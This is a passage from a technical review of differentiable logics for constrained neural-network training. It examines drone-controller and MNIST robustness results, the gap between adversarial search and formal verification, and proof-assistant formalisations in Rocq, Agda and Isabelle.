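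Flinkow and colleagues had also examined whether each implication's derivatives raise the truth value of the conclusion when the premise is credible, and lower that of the premise when the conclusion is not. Only the older product implication did both well, but it had the lowest accuracy in the table on CIFAR-10. They conclude that strong derivatives matter more than any of the theoretical properties, and that the best logic depends on the task. The first claim is hard to test because "strong" has no definition comparable to that of shadow-lifting.

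A 2025 case study by Flinkow and colleagues adds less evidence than it first appears to. They trained a controller for a gliding drone that takes six measurements as input and shifts the drone's centre of mass. One requirement is that the output f(x) stays between 0.184 and 0.19 when the drone is near its intended path at a suitable angle. After ordinary training, none of the attacked samples met this requirement. Training with DL2 raised the share that met it to 95.31%, Yager logic to 85.94%, and Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic each to 82.81%.

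The output can't be below 0.184 and above 0.19 at once, so at least one of the two comparisons always equals 1. Every fuzzy "and" satisfies T(1, a) = a, so the four fuzzy losses are the same function. Yager's small lead must therefore come from the numerical details of the code or from chance. All the percentages in the drone results are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of 64 samples, and the lead would then be two samples. The controller became less accurate under every logic, and for this requirement its typical error roughly tripled.

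Better experiments could still find an effect of shadow-lifting. A fair test would hold the comparisons fixed, start with several violated conjuncts of similar value, and include STL_ν. Affeldt and colleagues argue that comparing logics empirically cannot give a principled answer to how to design a differentiable logic, but so far the proofs haven't shown which design works best in practice either.

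### Verification after training

The 2024 comparison also shows how far a good score on attacked images is from a proof. Flinkow and colleagues trained a very small network on MNIST and used Vehicle to pass the requirement to Marabou. The tools could not handle standard robustness, which involves two runs of the network. They used a simpler requirement: for every image within ε, the score of the correct class, before conversion to a probability, must be at least 3. They trained with ε = 0.4 and then checked 500 test images, allowing 30 seconds each. The percentages leave out the images on which Marabou ran out of time:

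| Loss | Attacked, ε = 0.4 | Proved, ε = 0.1 | Proved, ε = 0.2 | Proved, ε = 0.3 | Proved, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 79.68% | 49.87% | 0.68% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 100% | 99.80% | 92.98% | 55.29% | 20.51% |
| Fuzzy | 100% | 99.80% | 92.70% | 52.16% | 9.22% |

Training with a logic raised the proved share at ε = 0.2 from under 1% to about 93%. At ε = 0.4, the search found no violation for either trained network. But for the DL2 network, Marabou proved the requirement for 73 images, timed out on 144, and finished without a proof on the remaining 283. Marabou is a complete verifier, so each of those 283 images has a violation that the search missed.

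A search gives only a lower bound on the largest loss in the region. If L* is that largest loss and the search finds an input with loss L, then L ≤ L*, so L = 0 is compatible with any value of L*. A proof needs an upper bound, and Flinkow and colleagues propose to look next at certified training, which uses such bounds. Even a proof for every test image would cover only the regions around those images, not the images the network is given later.

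### What lies outside the proofs

The Rocq theorems don't cover the search or the optimiser used in training, and even a perfect optimiser would not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the specification. Suppose the data are best fitted by a single weight w = 3, with loss (w − 3)², and the specification requires w ≤ 2, with the DL2 penalty max(w − 2, 0). Their sum is smallest at w = 2.5, which violates the specification by 0.5. The penalty would have to be weighted at least twice as heavily for the minimum to move to w = 2. Soundness of the logic guarantees that a formula is true if its value is the one for true, but not that training reaches that value.

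Rounding errors can also change whether a formula counts as true. In 64-bit floating point, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the true comparison 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 has a DL2 penalty of about 5.6 · 10^(−17) instead of 0. It is worse when a false formula counts as true, which can happen when DL2's product for "or" rounds to zero, as in the robustness loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, eight comparisons joined by "or" that each fail by 10^(−6) are enough. Programs also return a gradient at points where the minimum has no derivative, and the theorems don't determine which gradient.

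Finally, the Python libraries in these experiments and Vehicle's compiler are separate from the Rocq files, so a theorem applies to this code only if the code implements the same formulas. The 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues prints DL2's operations swapped, with multiplication for "and" and addition for "or". In a program, that mistake would make a conjunction count as true whenever one conjunct is true.

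### Other routes to a checked loss

The Agda work on Vehicle concerns verification, not training losses. *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) verifies in Agda a procedure that translates suitably typed specifications into solver queries. The theorem rules out translation errors in this procedure that could lead to a "proof" of the wrong property. However, the compiler that users run is a Haskell program, not code generated from the Agda proof.

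Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, went further towards running code. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to formalise a temporal logic over finite sequences of states, which has the "always" and "eventually" operators that LDL lacks. They defined a loss for its formulas and proved that the loss is sound and that a second function is its derivative. Isabelle then generated OCaml code for both functions, which they connected to PyTorch and used to train movements that avoid obstacles or patrol between places. Chevallier and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a version for tensors, the arrays that training libraries use.

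In the Isabelle work, the training code is generated from the checked definition, which removes the risk of flipping a sign between the proof and the program. The Rocq work covers more logics and compares their algebra, but its definitions use abstract real numbers and can't be run as they stand. Generated code still has to replace real numbers with floating-point ones and depends on an unverified optimiser.
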